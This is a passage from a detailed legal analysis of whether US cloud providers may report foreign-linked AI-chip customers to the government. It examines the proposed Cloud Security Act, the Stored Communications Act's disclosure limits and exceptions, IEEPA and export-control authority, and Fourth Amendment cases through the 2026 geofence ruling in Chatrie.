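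The exceptions apply only to certain chips and cloud products. Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office presents the bill as a response to customers who rent advanced AI chips that export controls stop them from buying. The exceptions are therefore poorly suited to hackers who briefly rent ordinary servers, the problem that led to the 2021 order on identity checks.

The customer must also have a connection to a "specified foreign entity", the tax-law term that Gottheimer's January draft used. Congress wrote the definition in 2025 to keep certain foreign-controlled businesses from claiming clean-energy tax credits. It covers the governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, citizens of those countries who are not also US citizens or permanent residents, and companies organized or based there. It also covers companies that any of these governments, citizens or companies control, generally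 by owning more than half. Others are covered because they are on certain lists, such as people under US financial sanctions, companies that the Pentagon has identified as Chinese military companies, and six Chinese battery makers.

The Singapore company would qualify if its Chinese parent owned 60 percent of it, but generally not if the parent owned 40 percent. A Chinese doctoral student in Boston on a student visa would also qualify, as would a Toronto start-up owned by the student's family in Shanghai. The export rule of November 2026 depends instead on where the customer or its ultimate parent is headquartered, so it might not treat the Toronto start-up as Chinese. A broad definition in a tax credit costs a company money, but in a reporting exception it would determine whose private records a provider may give to the government without legal process.

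A provider can apply the definition only if it knows who owns the customer, and an exception to a disclosure ban does not require providers to collect that information. Gottheimer's January draft, *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), would have required identity checks.

### Whether reporting would be voluntary

The release from Gottheimer's office calls reporting voluntary, but it also quotes Moolenaar as saying the bill "will require" cloud platforms to verify their users' identities. That description fits the January draft better than it fits a set of exceptions to the SCA.

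But the amendment covers disclosures that export-control regulations require, as well as those a provider chooses to make. It does not itself require disclosure. If the Commerce Department wrote a regulation that did, providers could no longer object that the SCA forbids them to comply.

If the department ordered providers to report every specified foreign entity that rents more than 1,000 advanced chips, providers would have to report the Singapore company, which rents 4,000, whether or not anyone suspected it. The narrow exception would then support a raw-data design for customers with ties to the four countries.

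The department would also need authority over the rental. The law firm Crowell & Moring's note *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (January 2026) explains that the department did not treat cloud services as exports. The November rule restricts rented computing by controlling chip shipments to data centers abroad, so it does not cover chips already in Virginia. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, would let the department control foreigners' use of restricted chips over a network.

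Representative Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, offered that act as an addition to the defense bill. Lawler's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* defines "remote access" to include reckless or negligent access as well as deliberate access. If Congress passed both measures, the department could regulate the rental under one and require reports about it under the other without breaching the SCA.

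The amendment lets whoever later writes the export regulations decide whether to require reports and at what threshold. A sponsor who wanted reporting to stay voluntary could delete the words about required disclosures, while one who wanted compulsory reports could keep those words and have Congress write the threshold into the statute.

### Reports of child sexual abuse

US law already has a compulsory reporting system for which the SCA makes exceptions. An online provider that learns of apparent child sexual abuse material on its service must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit clearing house that passes reports to the police. A provider that knowingly and willfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 for a first offense if it has at least 100 million monthly users, and up to $600,000 if it has fewer.

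The provider largely decides what goes into the report, which may include the suspect's email address, IP address and location, the images themselves, and the full message that contained them. Providers do not have to remove the suspect's identity, since the police need it to find the person, but the payment information listed in the law excludes personally identifying details. Providers must keep what they report for a year. They have no duty to search their customers' files for such material.

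This system shows that a reporting duty and the SCA can coexist if Congress writes an exception for it. Congress also put this system's trigger in the statute, which requires that a provider actually know of facts that point to one of a list of crimes. The cloud amendment leaves the trigger to regulations, which the Commerce Department could change.

The comparison is weaker on what providers would report. Possessing these images is a crime, and software can recognize known ones by comparing digital fingerprints, but no fingerprint can show that a training run serves a foreign army. Renting the chips may also be legal. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) wrote in May that Chinese customers could lawfully rent advanced chips, including in data centers inside the United States, though the November rule has since restricted some rentals abroad. US companies may already break export rules if they knowingly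 support certain foreign weapons or military-intelligence work, but a provider can rarely tell from a bill what a model is for.

Sending cloud reports to a clearing house might keep some files away from officials, but the benefit would be smaller if courts treated the clearing house as part of the government.

### Sharing signs of a cyberattack

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is closer to what the sponsors say they want. It allows but does not require companies to share "cyber threat indicators" with one another and with the federal government "notwithstanding any other provision of law", which includes the SCA. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) notes that the act also protects companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share indicators.

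An indicator is information needed to describe or identify a threat, such as the address of a server that controls infected computers, a sample of malicious software, or a method of exploiting a flaw. Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove, by hand or with software, anything it knows to be personal information about a specific individual that is not directly related to the threat. If hackers broke into the Singapore company's account and attacked a bank from it, the provider could report the IP addresses behind the attack. It would have to leave out the Frankfurt administrator's name and telephone number, unless the administrator was part of the attack.

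The act also limits federal agencies to using the information for cybersecurity and a short list of other purposes, including preventing serious physical harm and prosecuting espionage. They generally may not use it to regulate the lawful activities of the companies that share it.

The 2015 act does not cover the case the Cloud Security Act is meant for. A Chinese-owned company that pays for 4,000 chips and trains a model on them has not attacked anyone's computers, so its rental is not a threat indicator. A provider that reported it as one would risk losing the 2015 act's protection.

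Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, whose member companies share cyber threat information, told Roll Call that the act's current definitions could cover much of what AI requires. He still wanted Congress to add terms for new problems such as distillation attacks, in which someone sends a rival's AI model many questions and trains another model on the answers. These attacks are closer to the act's subject than an ordinary cloud rental is, because the victim can see the suspicious questions arriving.

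The cloud exceptions could borrow the 2015 act's safeguards, but the act's rule on personal data would need to change. A warning about malicious software is usually still useful without the attacker's name, but a report that a Chinese company is renting chips is useless without the company's name. A workable rule might keep the names of the company and its owners in the report and remove the names of employees unconnected to the suspected activity.

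### Objections from both sides

Supporters of raw-data reporting think a voluntary exception would produce too few reports. A provider can say nothing and keep the customer, and real contracts can be much larger than the Singapore company's. The Carnegie Endowment reports that large cloud companies are investing more than $21 billion in AI infrastructure across Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and that Chinese customers have reserved much of the computing capacity for five to seven years. A provider that had built a data center around such a contract would be reluctant to report the tenant. Voluntary reports would also miss a customer that splits its work among several providers, since none of them would see anything suspicious.

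A contribution to *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that the government should require cloud providers to verify who uses their machines and report it to federal authorities, and that this would close the gap that let Chinese entities use restricted computing undetected. The exception lacks these identity checks, but Congress could add them and still let providers decide whom to report.

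People who want legal process each time object that the exception would let the government receive private files because a company suspected something. An official who could not get a warrant for the Singapore company's code might call the provider and suggest a voluntary report. A provider that sells cloud services to the Pentagon, or needs export licenses, may find it hard to refuse. A statutory exception would remove the SCA's ban but not any Fourth Amendment limits, which matter most if officials have pressed for the disclosure.

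Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, has raised a similar worry about official pressure in the fight over renewing the 2015 act. He told Roll Call that he would support a long renewal only with an amendment to stop the government from using the FBI to threaten social media companies over speech. His amendment concerns speech rather than customer data, but a law that permits voluntary disclosure does little to stop officials from pressuring a company to disclose.

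The definition of a specified foreign entity also creates a risk that providers will treat a customer's nationality as evidence of misuse. A compliance officer with 50 large customers, three of them Chinese-owned, could report all three and feel safe. The good-faith test should prevent this, because ownership alone does not show misuse. But customers might never learn of the reports, and so be unable to challenge them.

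The objection about silence is strongest if reporting stays voluntary, while the objection about suspicionless disclosure grows stronger if export regulations make reporting compulsory. A narrower bill could partly address the second objection by letting providers disclose only records and requiring a warrant for content. This limit would exclude little, since providers are most likely to have ownership documents and billing records.

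### Where the proposals stand

The House sent the Cloud Security Act to its Judiciary Committee, which oversees the SCA. Moolenaar is the only cosponsor, and the bill has not become law.

The defense bill offered a faster route. The House Armed Services Committee released the final version on December 8, 2026 (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). The *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also contains an intelligence act, a water-projects act and a forestry act, so a change to cloud law would not be out of place. It is unclear whether the final bill includes the cloud exceptions.

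The 2015 act was still in force on December 8 but was set to expire on December 11. Its original ten-year term ended in 2025, and Congress has since let it lapse several times between short renewals. Daniel told Roll Call that companies' sharing had not changed much, but that the uncertainty may have discouraged new organizations from starting to share.

In November, 35 business groups asked Congress to include a ten-year renewal of the 2015 information sharing law in the defense bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The House version included one, but the Senate version did not. On the day the committee released the final defense bill, the House introduced a stopgap spending bill that would extend the law again and fund the government until March 19, 2027 (Matishak, 2026, *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief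 reprieve*).

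## Does the Stored Communications Act forbid standing reports?

On the most natural reading of the SCA, a cloud provider that sells computing to the public cannot send customer records to the Commerce Department, so it may need a new reporting exception. Section 2702 of title 18 of the US Code bars the provider from volunteering the records, and section 2703 limits how the government may demand them. A standing reporting rule conflicts with both sections unless the customer has agreed to the report or another federal statute overrides the SCA.

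### Which providers the act covers

Section 2711 of the SCA (*Definitions for chapter*) defines a remote computing service (RCS) as "the provision to the public of computer storage or processing services" over an electronic communications system. The department's 2024 proposal defined IaaS as a product that offers a consumer "processing, storage, networks, or other fundamental computing resources." Salgado and Litt compared the two definitions and concluded that IaaS providers appear to fall under the SCA. The IaaS definition is slightly wider because it includes networks. But the SCA also covers electronic communication services (ECS), which let users send and receive messages, and a company that sells only network connections may be one.

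Congress had a similar business in mind in 1986. A Senate committee report on the bill described hospitals, banks and other businesses that sent their data to an outside company's computers for processing. Nguyen (2011), in *Cloud Cover*, argued that the SCA was "frozen in a 1980s conception" of electronic communications and might not apply to many cloud services. That criticism is stronger for social networks than for IaaS, which closely resembles the old business of renting time on another company's computer.

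The words "to the public" may exclude some cloud companies. In *Andersen Consulting v. UOP* (1998), a federal court in Illinois held that a company did not serve the public by giving a contractor access to its internal email. Most cloud companies rent to anyone who can pay, and they probably still serve the public when they reserve some chips for one customer. But a company that builds a data center for the exclusive use of one AI developer could argue that it is not an RCS provider. AI developers train some of their largest models in data centers like this. The SCA may therefore give less protection to records of the training runs that worry governments most than to a small start-up's billing records.

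The act might partly cover even a private cluster. Section 2703 applies to an ECS whether or not it serves the public, so if the cluster lets its users exchange messages, the government may still need legal process to demand their records.

A landlord that supplies only a building, power and cooling is not an RCS provider, because the tenant's own machines do the storage and processing. The SCA would not stop the government from making such landlords report who their tenants are and how much electricity they use. But if the tenant is a cloud company, the landlord probably doesn't know who rents the chips. A landlord that owns the servers and rents them out over a network provides processing, and the SCA would cover it if it served the public.

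Resellers that serve the public are RCS providers too, even if another company owns the machines. The SCA would let a foreign reseller report to its US provider, as the 2024 proposal required, because the US provider is a private company. But the SCA restricts what the US provider may pass on to the department. The US provider could argue that the report was about the reseller's customer and not its own, but the report would also contain information about the reseller's account.

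Model weights less obviously count as "communications". Federal law defines an electronic communication broadly enough to include almost any transfer of data over a network. Section 2702 protects what a customer sends to an RCS provider electronically, and material "created by means of computer processing" of what the customer sent. If the hypothetical Singapore company uploads its code and training data, and the chips turn them into weights, the weights fit the second category.

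The content rules fit the weights less well if the company ships its training data to Virginia on hard drives, because the provider did not receive the data electronically. But weights outside those rules are probably still "other information pertaining to" a customer, which the provider also may not volunteer to the government.

The content rule also applies only if the contract does not allow the provider to look at the material for purposes other than storage or processing. In 2024, a California appeals court held that Snap and Meta fell outside the SCA because they used customers' content for their own business, and the state's supreme court agreed to review the decision. IaaS contracts seldom allow such use. The ban on disclosing records has no similar condition, so a provider that used its customers' content this way still could not freely report their names and bills.

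### The ban on disclosure and its exceptions

The closest precedent for a standing report concerns prepaid cell phones. In 2011, Puerto Rico passed a law requiring sellers to send the government each buyer's name, address and telephone number within 30 days, along with the phone's make, model and serial number. The government wanted to trace phones that people used anonymously for crimes such as extortion. Sellers that failed to report faced fines of up to $25,000 per violation. In *Telecommunications Regulatory Board of Puerto Rico v. CTIA* (2014), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit held that the law conflicted with the SCA and upheld an order against enforcing it.

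Puerto Rico argued that the SCA protected only records of particular communications, such as call logs, and not a name that a shop took down at the time of sale. The court disagreed, because section 2703 lists names and addresses among the details that require at least a subpoena. That reasoning also applies to the names, addresses and payment details in the 2024 proposal. The Commerce Department has one advantage over Puerto Rico, because it would be relying on a federal statute, while a territory's law gives way to a conflicting federal statute.

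The SCA may not protect information that a customer has already made public. In *Airbnb, Inc. v. City of Boston* (2019), the U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts refused to block monthly reports of details that appeared in public rental listings. It did block reports of how many nights each home was occupied, relying on the Fourth Amendment. A cloud provider could probably confirm a contract that its customer had announced in a press release, but customers seldom publish how many chips they rent and for how long.

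Consent is the exception most likely to support a standing report. Section 2702, in the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* (2018), lets a provider disclose records, and even content, with the customer's lawful consent. Section 2703 lets the government demand records when it has that consent. The department could therefore try to require providers to rent large numbers of chips only to customers who consent to the reports in their contracts. The Singapore company is the customer, so the SCA would not require separate consent from its administrator in Frankfurt, though European law might.

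A New York City ordinance required home-rental websites to report on their hosts every month and to obtain the hosts' consent. It let a site treat continued use as consent. The sites objected that hosts would have no real choice. In January 2019, a federal judge blocked the ordinance under the Fourth Amendment but was not convinced that it violated the SCA. The judge noted that the sites' privacy policies already warned hosts that their data might go to the authorities.

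Those policies are weak evidence of consent. Airbnb's policy allowed the company to disclose data when "required or permitted to do so by law". If the law permits disclosure only with consent, a customer who agrees to whatever the law permits has not given that consent. A contract that named the agency, the records and the reporting threshold would be much safer for a cloud provider. It could still fail if a court decided that customers do not lawfully consent when every US provider must insist on the same clause.

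A provider may also disclose records when this is necessary to deliver the service or to protect its own rights or property. For example, it could tell the FBI about a customer who paid with a stolen card or broke into its systems. A paying customer who trains a large model has done neither. If reporting customers to avoid a government fine counted as protecting the provider's property, any agency could create an exception to the SCA by threatening a penalty.

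The emergency exception covers a provider that believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. It would apply, for example, if a provider learned a customer was using its chips to plan a poisoning. The Center for Democracy & Technology's comment on the proposal, *NPRM on Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), describes the exception as requiring "imminent" risk. That is slightly too strict, because Congress removed the word "immediate" from the exception for records in 2006. Routine reports would still not qualify, because providers have 15 days to file them and most training runs endanger nobody. A president's declaration of a national emergency does not meet the test by itself.

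Providers may also give law enforcement content that they find by accident and that appears to relate to a crime. The SCA has no matching exception for records. The exception for content would not permit standing reports either, because a provider that searched customers' files to complete a report would not be finding the content by accident.

Under *18 USC 2711*, the ban on giving records to the government covers only U.S. federal, state and local departments and agencies. A provider could therefore send customer records to an industry group, and apparently to a foreign regulator. But if a regulation made providers report to a private group that forwarded every file to the Commerce Department, a court could easily treat the two steps as one disclosure. Congress wrote a separate exception for child-abuse reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which suggests that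 it did not want providers to rely on the center's private status.

Totals across a provider's customers, such as the chip-hours it sold to foreign companies last year, probably fall outside the ban because they do not concern a particular customer. Removing the name from a report on one customer might not avoid the ban, because so few companies rent 60,000 advanced chips that officials could often guess which one it was.

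### What legal process can obtain

Section 2703 of the Stored Communications Act (SCA), *Required disclosure of customer communications or records*, governs subpoenas, court orders and warrants for customer data. A separate section of the SCA covers national security letters, and section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) covers the directives issued under it.

| Instrument | Who approves it | What the government needs | What it can obtain |
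|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Usually no judge | Relevance to an investigation | Name, address, session times, type and length of service, account numbers, network addresses, means of payment |
| Court order | A judge | Specific facts showing that the records are relevant and material to an ongoing criminal investigation | Other customer records, such as detailed logs of chip use |
| Warrant | A judge | Probable cause | Content and any customer records |
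| National security letter | A senior FBI official | Written certification that the records are relevant to a terrorism or counterintelligence investigation | Name, address, length of service, toll billing records |
| Section 702 directive | The attorney general and the director of national intelligence, under rules that a court reviews each year | A foreign target believed to be abroad, and a foreign intelligence purpose | The target's communications, including content |

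Investigators can obtain only part of a cloud bill with a subpoena. The statutory list includes the type of service and the means of payment, but not the amount charged or the number of chips. Investigators could use a subpoena to learn that the Singapore company rents AI chips and pays by bank transfer. They would probably need a court order to learn that it used 5.76 million chip-hours, though they might be able to estimate this roughly from session times.

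Congress created this difference in 1994. Until then, the government could obtain any customer record with a subpoena. According to a House committee report that the U.S. Court of Appeals for the First Circuit quoted in the Puerto Rico case, the higher standard for more revealing records would guard against "fishing expeditions".

The text of section 2703 protects content stored by an RCS provider less than the table suggests. The government can also use a subpoena or a court order to get that content if it tells the customer first, no matter how new the content is. Since the *Warshak* ruling on email in 2010, federal investigators have generally obtained warrants for content anyway.

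Under the Act's text, a subpoena is probably enough for the IP address records in the 2024 proposal, although the Center for Democracy & Technology thought it might not be. A subpoena can obtain session times and a customer's "temporarily assigned network address", which describes most log-in records fairly well. This reading is disputable because the phrase fits an internet company that assigns addresses to its own customers better than a cloud provider that records addresses other companies assigned. Records of which outside machines a customer's servers contacted are more revealing and would probably require a court order.

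SIIA's *E.O. 13984/E.O. 14110* (2024) raised a different objection to these records: that continuously logging customers' IP addresses would make providers operate an illegal "pen register", a device or process that records where communications come from and go to. Pen register law lets providers record such data to run and protect their services, so the objection is weak for logs they already keep. It is stronger if the government makes providers create new logs that they do not need for their own business.

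The Center's comment also overstates the reach of national security letters by claiming they can obtain customer information from RCS providers. Section 2709 applies to a "wire or electronic communication service provider" and does not mention RCS providers. Most large cloud companies also offer email, messaging or network services, so the FBI could send them a letter about those services. A company that only rents out chips would have a good reason to resist a letter. In any case, letters could not replace standing reports, because only the FBI can issue them and each letter must identify a particular person, organization or account.

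Section 702 covers cloud companies more clearly, since FISA's definition of a service provider includes RCS providers. In 2024, Congress added other businesses with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, which may include data-center landlords that the SCA doesn't cover. Intelligence agencies could target the Singapore company if they expected to obtain foreign intelligence, but they could not use section 702 to collect a file on every large customer. The 2024 renewal ran only until April 2026, so the power depends on further extensions. If it lapses, directives can continue until the court's latest yearly approval expires.

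Administrative subpoenas can cover more than one customer at a time. According to a summary on the legal information site Justia, a California appeals court upheld San Francisco's subpoena to the rental site HomeAway for data on rentals in the city, rejecting HomeAway's argument that the subpoena violated the SCA. The Commerce Department might likewise subpoena the basic details of a provider's largest customers, but it would have to issue a demand, which the provider could challenge before complying.

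Officials who fear that a provider will delete evidence can, without going to a judge, require it to preserve existing records for 90 days and renew the request for another 90. This partly answers the complaint that hackers disappear before legal process arrives, but it helps only once officials know which provider to ask.

### Whether emergency or export powers override the ban

Salgado and Litt argue that neither a regulation nor an executive order can override the SCA, so the Commerce Department would have to show that IEEPA itself does. They argue that it does not, because the SCA is newer than IEEPA, which dates from the 1970s, and more specific about customer records. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress added an exception to the SCA for life-threatening emergencies, but did not add one for emergencies that the president declares.

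The best reply begins with IEEPA's power to demand complete information, including through reports. The SCA never mentions IEEPA, and courts are reluctant to find that a later law silently repealed part of an earlier one. Defenders of reporting can therefore argue that Salgado and Litt's position, rather than their own, requires an implied repeal. They can also dispute which law is more specific, since the SCA covers a particular type of record and IEEPA a particular type of threat.

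The defenders can also cite government practice. Under Treasury Department sanctions rules based on IEEPA, a US company that blocks a sanctioned person's property must report it within ten business days, and the rules do not exempt cloud providers. But these reports concern people the government has already identified, and an agency's practice does not settle what the SCA means.

Courts try to give effect to both statutes when two seem to conflict, and here they can. The SCA allows disclosure in response to an administrative subpoena that a federal statute authorizes, and IEEPA lets the government demand business records. The department could use that power to ask for a particular customer's basic details without violating either law. It would lose only the option of using IEEPA to collect one class of records through automatic reports. If IEEPA prevailed, a president could remove the SCA's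 limits for many foreign customers by declaring an emergency, and dozens of declared emergencies are usually in force.

The department might argue that its reporting rule is a kind of administrative subpoena. But a subpoena goes to a particular recipient, who can usually make the agency ask a court to enforce it. The 2024 proposal would have applied to every US provider indefinitely, with fines for those that failed to report.

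ECRA would give the department a better argument about timing because it became law in 2018, after the SCA. It also lets the department require records and other information from people subject to export controls. But ECRA grants this authority in general terms and includes a subpoena power, so a court could reconcile it with the SCA in the same way. In March 2018, a few months before ECRA became law, Congress added exceptions to the SCA for certain orders from foreign governments but none for export controls. ECRA would help only if the rental fell under export controls, which is doubtful for chips inside the United States.

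Courts have often refused to add exceptions to the SCA's list. In *Facebook v. Wint* (2019), a man charged with murder in Washington, DC, subpoenaed Facebook for the contents of certain accounts to prepare his defense. The trial court held Facebook in contempt for refusing, but the District of Columbia Court of Appeals reversed because the SCA has no exception for a defendant's subpoena. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), a California court also found no exception for subpoenas in civil lawsuits.

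These cases help the opponents of standing reports, though they are not exact precedents. In both, private parties wanted content, whereas the Commerce Department is a government agency and would rely on a statute that expressly mentions reports. But the courts reasoned that Congress listed the exceptions and judges should not add to them, and that reasoning applies equally to customer records.

In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (2026), the Supreme Court held that IEEPA's power to regulate imports does not include a power to impose tariffs. The ruling leaves the reporting power intact, because IEEPA mentions reports but not tariffs. It may still help providers, because it makes courts less likely to read into IEEPA a power that Congress did not spell out, such as a power to set aside privacy statutes.

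A court would not have to defer to the department's view either, because the Supreme Court held in *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) that judges must decide for themselves what ambiguous statutes mean. Salgado and Litt have the better argument under IEEPA, and probably under ECRA too, but it remains untested for cloud reporting.

### Who could sue

Under Section 2707, a customer who sues over a knowing violation of the SCA can recover actual damages and any profits the provider made from the violation, with a minimum award of $1,000. A court can add legal fees, and punitive damages if the violation was willful. Two federal appeals courts have held that customers must prove some actual harm to receive even the minimum. Harm would be difficult to prove if the department only filed their records away.

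Foreign customers can probably sue as well. In *Suzlon Energy v. Microsoft* (2011), a federal appeals court held that the law protected an Indian citizen's emails on a US server. The Singapore company may therefore have a stronger claim under the SCA than under the Fourth Amendment, at least for records in Virginia.

These damages would probably not deter a provider from obeying a reporting rule. If a provider reported 2,000 customers and each won $1,000, it would owe $2 million plus legal costs. Under the 2024 proposal, failing to report the Singapore company alone could have cost the provider about $23 million.

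Providers would also have defenses. Section 2703 bars lawsuits over disclosures that comply with a warrant, subpoena or similar authority under the SCA, but a Commerce Department regulation probably does not qualify as such an authority. Section 2707 separately protects a provider that relied in good faith on a statutory authorization. The provider would argue that it relied on IEEPA as the department interpreted it.

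Carlton Fields' *Ninth Circuit Provides Clarity and Eases Compliance for Telecom Service Providers*, a law firm's note, describes *Sams v. Yahoo* (2013), in which the court applied the good-faith defense to protect a provider that had obeyed a subpoena that looked valid. A published federal regulation would look at least as official as a subpoena. But a customer could argue that the provider knew the rule was unlawful, especially if the provider's trade group had told the department that the rule violated the SCA.

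IEEPA gives broader protection to anyone who acts in good faith in reliance on the statute or its regulations. It probably covers providers even if a court later strikes the rule down, because that is when they would need it most. A customer might instead sue the United States, which must pay at least $10,000 to someone harmed by a willful violation of the SCA. The department would answer that it had believed its rule was lawful.

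A provider or trade association would do better to sue before the first report was due. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, sued Puerto Rico within two months of the prepaid-phone law's signing and won a permanent injunction later that year. Cloud providers could use the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets courts set aside unlawful agency rules, to bring a similar case against a regulation based on IEEPA. But ECRA exempts export-control rules from such review, so a provider fighting a reporting rule under ECRA might have to refuse to report, risk a fine, and raise the SCA in its defense.

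## Does the Fourth Amendment protect cloud records?

Congress could rewrite the SCA to allow standing reports, but it cannot remove the Fourth Amendment's limits by statute. The Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, so a court first has to decide whether the government has searched anything. The main test comes from *Katz v. United States* (1967), in which FBI agents recorded a man's calls from a public phone booth. Officials conduct a search if they intrude on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable. Any search must be reasonable, which in a criminal investigation usually means officials need a warrant. If there was no search, the Amendment does not require them to get a warrant or even give a reason.

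### Bank records and dialed numbers

Two cases from the 1970s established the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose this protection for information they give to someone else.

In January 1973, firefighters found a distillery and untaxed whiskey in a Georgia warehouse rented by Mitch Miller. Two weeks later, Treasury agents took grand jury subpoenas to his two banks, which let them copy his checks, deposit slips and statements without telling him. Miller argued that the subpoenas were defective and that the court should exclude the records. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held 7–2 that he had no Fourth Amendment interest in the records.

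The justices reasoned that Miller neither owned nor possessed the records, which were the banks' business records of transactions they took part in. He had "voluntarily conveyed" the information to the banks, whose employees saw it in the ordinary course of business, and so he took the risk that they would pass it on. It did not matter that he might have expected them to use it only for banking, or that federal law made the banks keep the records. But the Supreme Court also contrasted the agents' narrowly directed subpoenas with a wide-ranging inquiry into people's intimate affairs. *Miller* is therefore a safer precedent for a subpoena about one cloud customer than for a report on every large customer.

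The other case, *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), began with a robbery in Baltimore in 1976. The victim, Patricia McDonough, started getting threatening calls from a man who said he was the robber. Police traced a car to Michael Lee Smith, and the telephone company agreed, without a warrant, to install a pen register at its offices to record the numbers dialed from his home. The device recorded a call to McDonough. The Supreme Court held by five votes to three that this was not a search. The majority reasoned that callers know they must give the number to the company and see long-distance numbers listed on their bills, and that the pen register did not record what was said.

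Smith pointed out that telephone companies did not usually record local calls. The majority answered that he had still given the number to equipment capable of recording it, and refused to make constitutional protection depend on a company's billing practices. The government could use the same reasoning against cloud customers. If a provider's machines can measure a customer's power use every second, the customer may have no stronger claim to privacy just because the provider normally discards the measurements.

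In their dissents in Smith v. Maryland (1979), Justice Potter Stewart objected that a list of dialed numbers could reveal the most intimate details of a person's life, and Justice Thurgood Marshall objected that people who need a telephone have no real choice about the risk of surveillance. The Court accepted much the same arguments in Carpenter v. United States (2018), which concerned cell phone location records.

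### Seven days of a phone's movements

Police in Detroit arrested four men for robbing Radio Shack and T-Mobile stores. One confessed, named 15 accomplices and gave the police some of their phone numbers. According to the UNC School of Government's case summary, *Carpenter v. United States*, prosecutors then used court orders under the Stored Communications Act (SCA) to get Timothy Carpenter's phone records. These showed which cell towers his phone had connected to and when, locating him an average of 101 times a day to within an area of one-eighth to four square miles.

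In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that obtaining seven days of cell phone location records was a search. Chief Justice John Roberts gave two reasons for not applying the third-party doctrine. The records were far more revealing than checks or dialed numbers, because people carry their phones into homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters. And phone users do not really choose to share the records, since a phone produces them automatically and modern life is hard to manage without one. Roberts was also troubled that police could look back at anyone's movements, including those of people who were not suspects when the carrier made the records.

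Carriers had created these records for their own business purposes, such as finding weak spots in their networks. After *Carpenter*, a cloud provider's own business records can therefore have constitutional protection. The prosecutors had followed the SCA, but their court order was not enough because it was issued without probable cause.

Roberts called the decision narrow. It left *Miller* and *Smith* in place, and he expected investigators to keep using subpoenas for most business records. The Court expressed no view on tracking a phone in real time, or on "tower dumps", which list every phone that connected to a particular tower during a certain period. It did not question security cameras, or business records that happen to reveal someone's location. It also left open whether its ruling applies to collection for foreign affairs or national security, which is how the Commerce Department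 would probably describe reports on foreign AI developers.

### Two hours near a credit union

In May 2019, a man took $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia. The police could not identify him, but he had seemed to be talking on a phone, so they got a geofence warrant, which orders a company to find the phones that were in a certain area at a certain time. The warrant went to Google, which at the time kept Location History records on its servers for users who had turned the feature on.

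The warrant had three steps. Google first gave the police anonymous data on every phone within 150 meters of the credit union from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after, which covered 19 users. The police chose nine, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, inside and outside that radius, still without names. The police then chose three, and Google identified them. One was Okello Chatrie, who had entered the area about ten minutes before the robbery.

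In *Chatrie v. United States*, decided on June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the police had conducted a search. Justice Elena Kagan wrote the opinion, which Roberts and Justices Sonia Sotomayor, Brett Kavanaugh and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined. She found that every reason for protecting Carpenter's records was at least as strong here. Location History commonly recorded a phone's position 720 times a day, compared with 101 in *Carpenter*. It was accurate to within about 20 meters and could estimate which floor of a building the phone was on.

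The government argued that two hours was too short to reveal much. Kagan replied that two hours can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally. More fundamentally, where the Amendment applies, it covers small amounts of information as well as large ones. The police use hindsight to choose their two hours from a complete record, so a short request does little to limit their power. She also doubted that courts could run a rule exempting short periods. If the limit were six hours, an officer might ask for six hours of data, skip thirty minutes, and ask for six more.

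The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to share his location, because users had to turn Location History on and only about a third of account holders had done so. But Google repeatedly prompted users to turn it on, and told Android users that their phones would not "work correctly" without it. The prompt did not tell them how often Google would record their location or that the police might get it. Kagan wrote that nearly everything people do on a smartphone involves turning on some service, and that they do not give up their privacy by doing ordinary things.

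The passage that matters most for cloud computing compares Location History, which users consulted and could edit, to a personal journal. In that respect, Location History resembled "emails, documents, photographs, or calendars", which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when Google stores them.

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search but would have dropped both the *Katz* test and the third-party doctrine. He would ask whether the police had searched Chatrie's "papers" or "effects", the Amendment's own terms. He took "effects" to mean personal property, and he thought Location History qualified because Google's terms called it the user's information, users could edit, export or delete it, and Virginia law treats computer data as property. He added that people still own what they hand to someone else for safekeeping, as when a driver gives car keys to a valet.

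Justices Samuel Alito, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett dissented. Alito thought Chatrie had given Google his location in return for a service, just as Miller had given a bank his financial details. He warned that, under the majority's reasoning, police might soon need a warrant for records of Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments. No other justice joined that part of his opinion, and Alito wrote that those records still fall "squarely within the third-party doctrine".

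The Supreme Court left open whether the warrant was valid and sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit, the appeals court in Virginia, to decide whether each step had probable cause and described the search precisely enough. Justices Jackson and Sotomayor would have held that the second and third steps failed because officers chose whom to examine without going back to a judge. The officers had first asked for more data on all 19 users and cut the list only because Google insisted. Under a raw-data design, officials would be just as free to pick customers for closer study, and they would have everyone's name from the start.

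Chatrie may not benefit from the ruling. According to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), courts will probably admit the evidence anyway, because the police relied on the warrant in good faith. Google has stored Location History on users' own devices since July 2025 and reports that it can no longer answer geofence warrants.

### How far the ruling reaches

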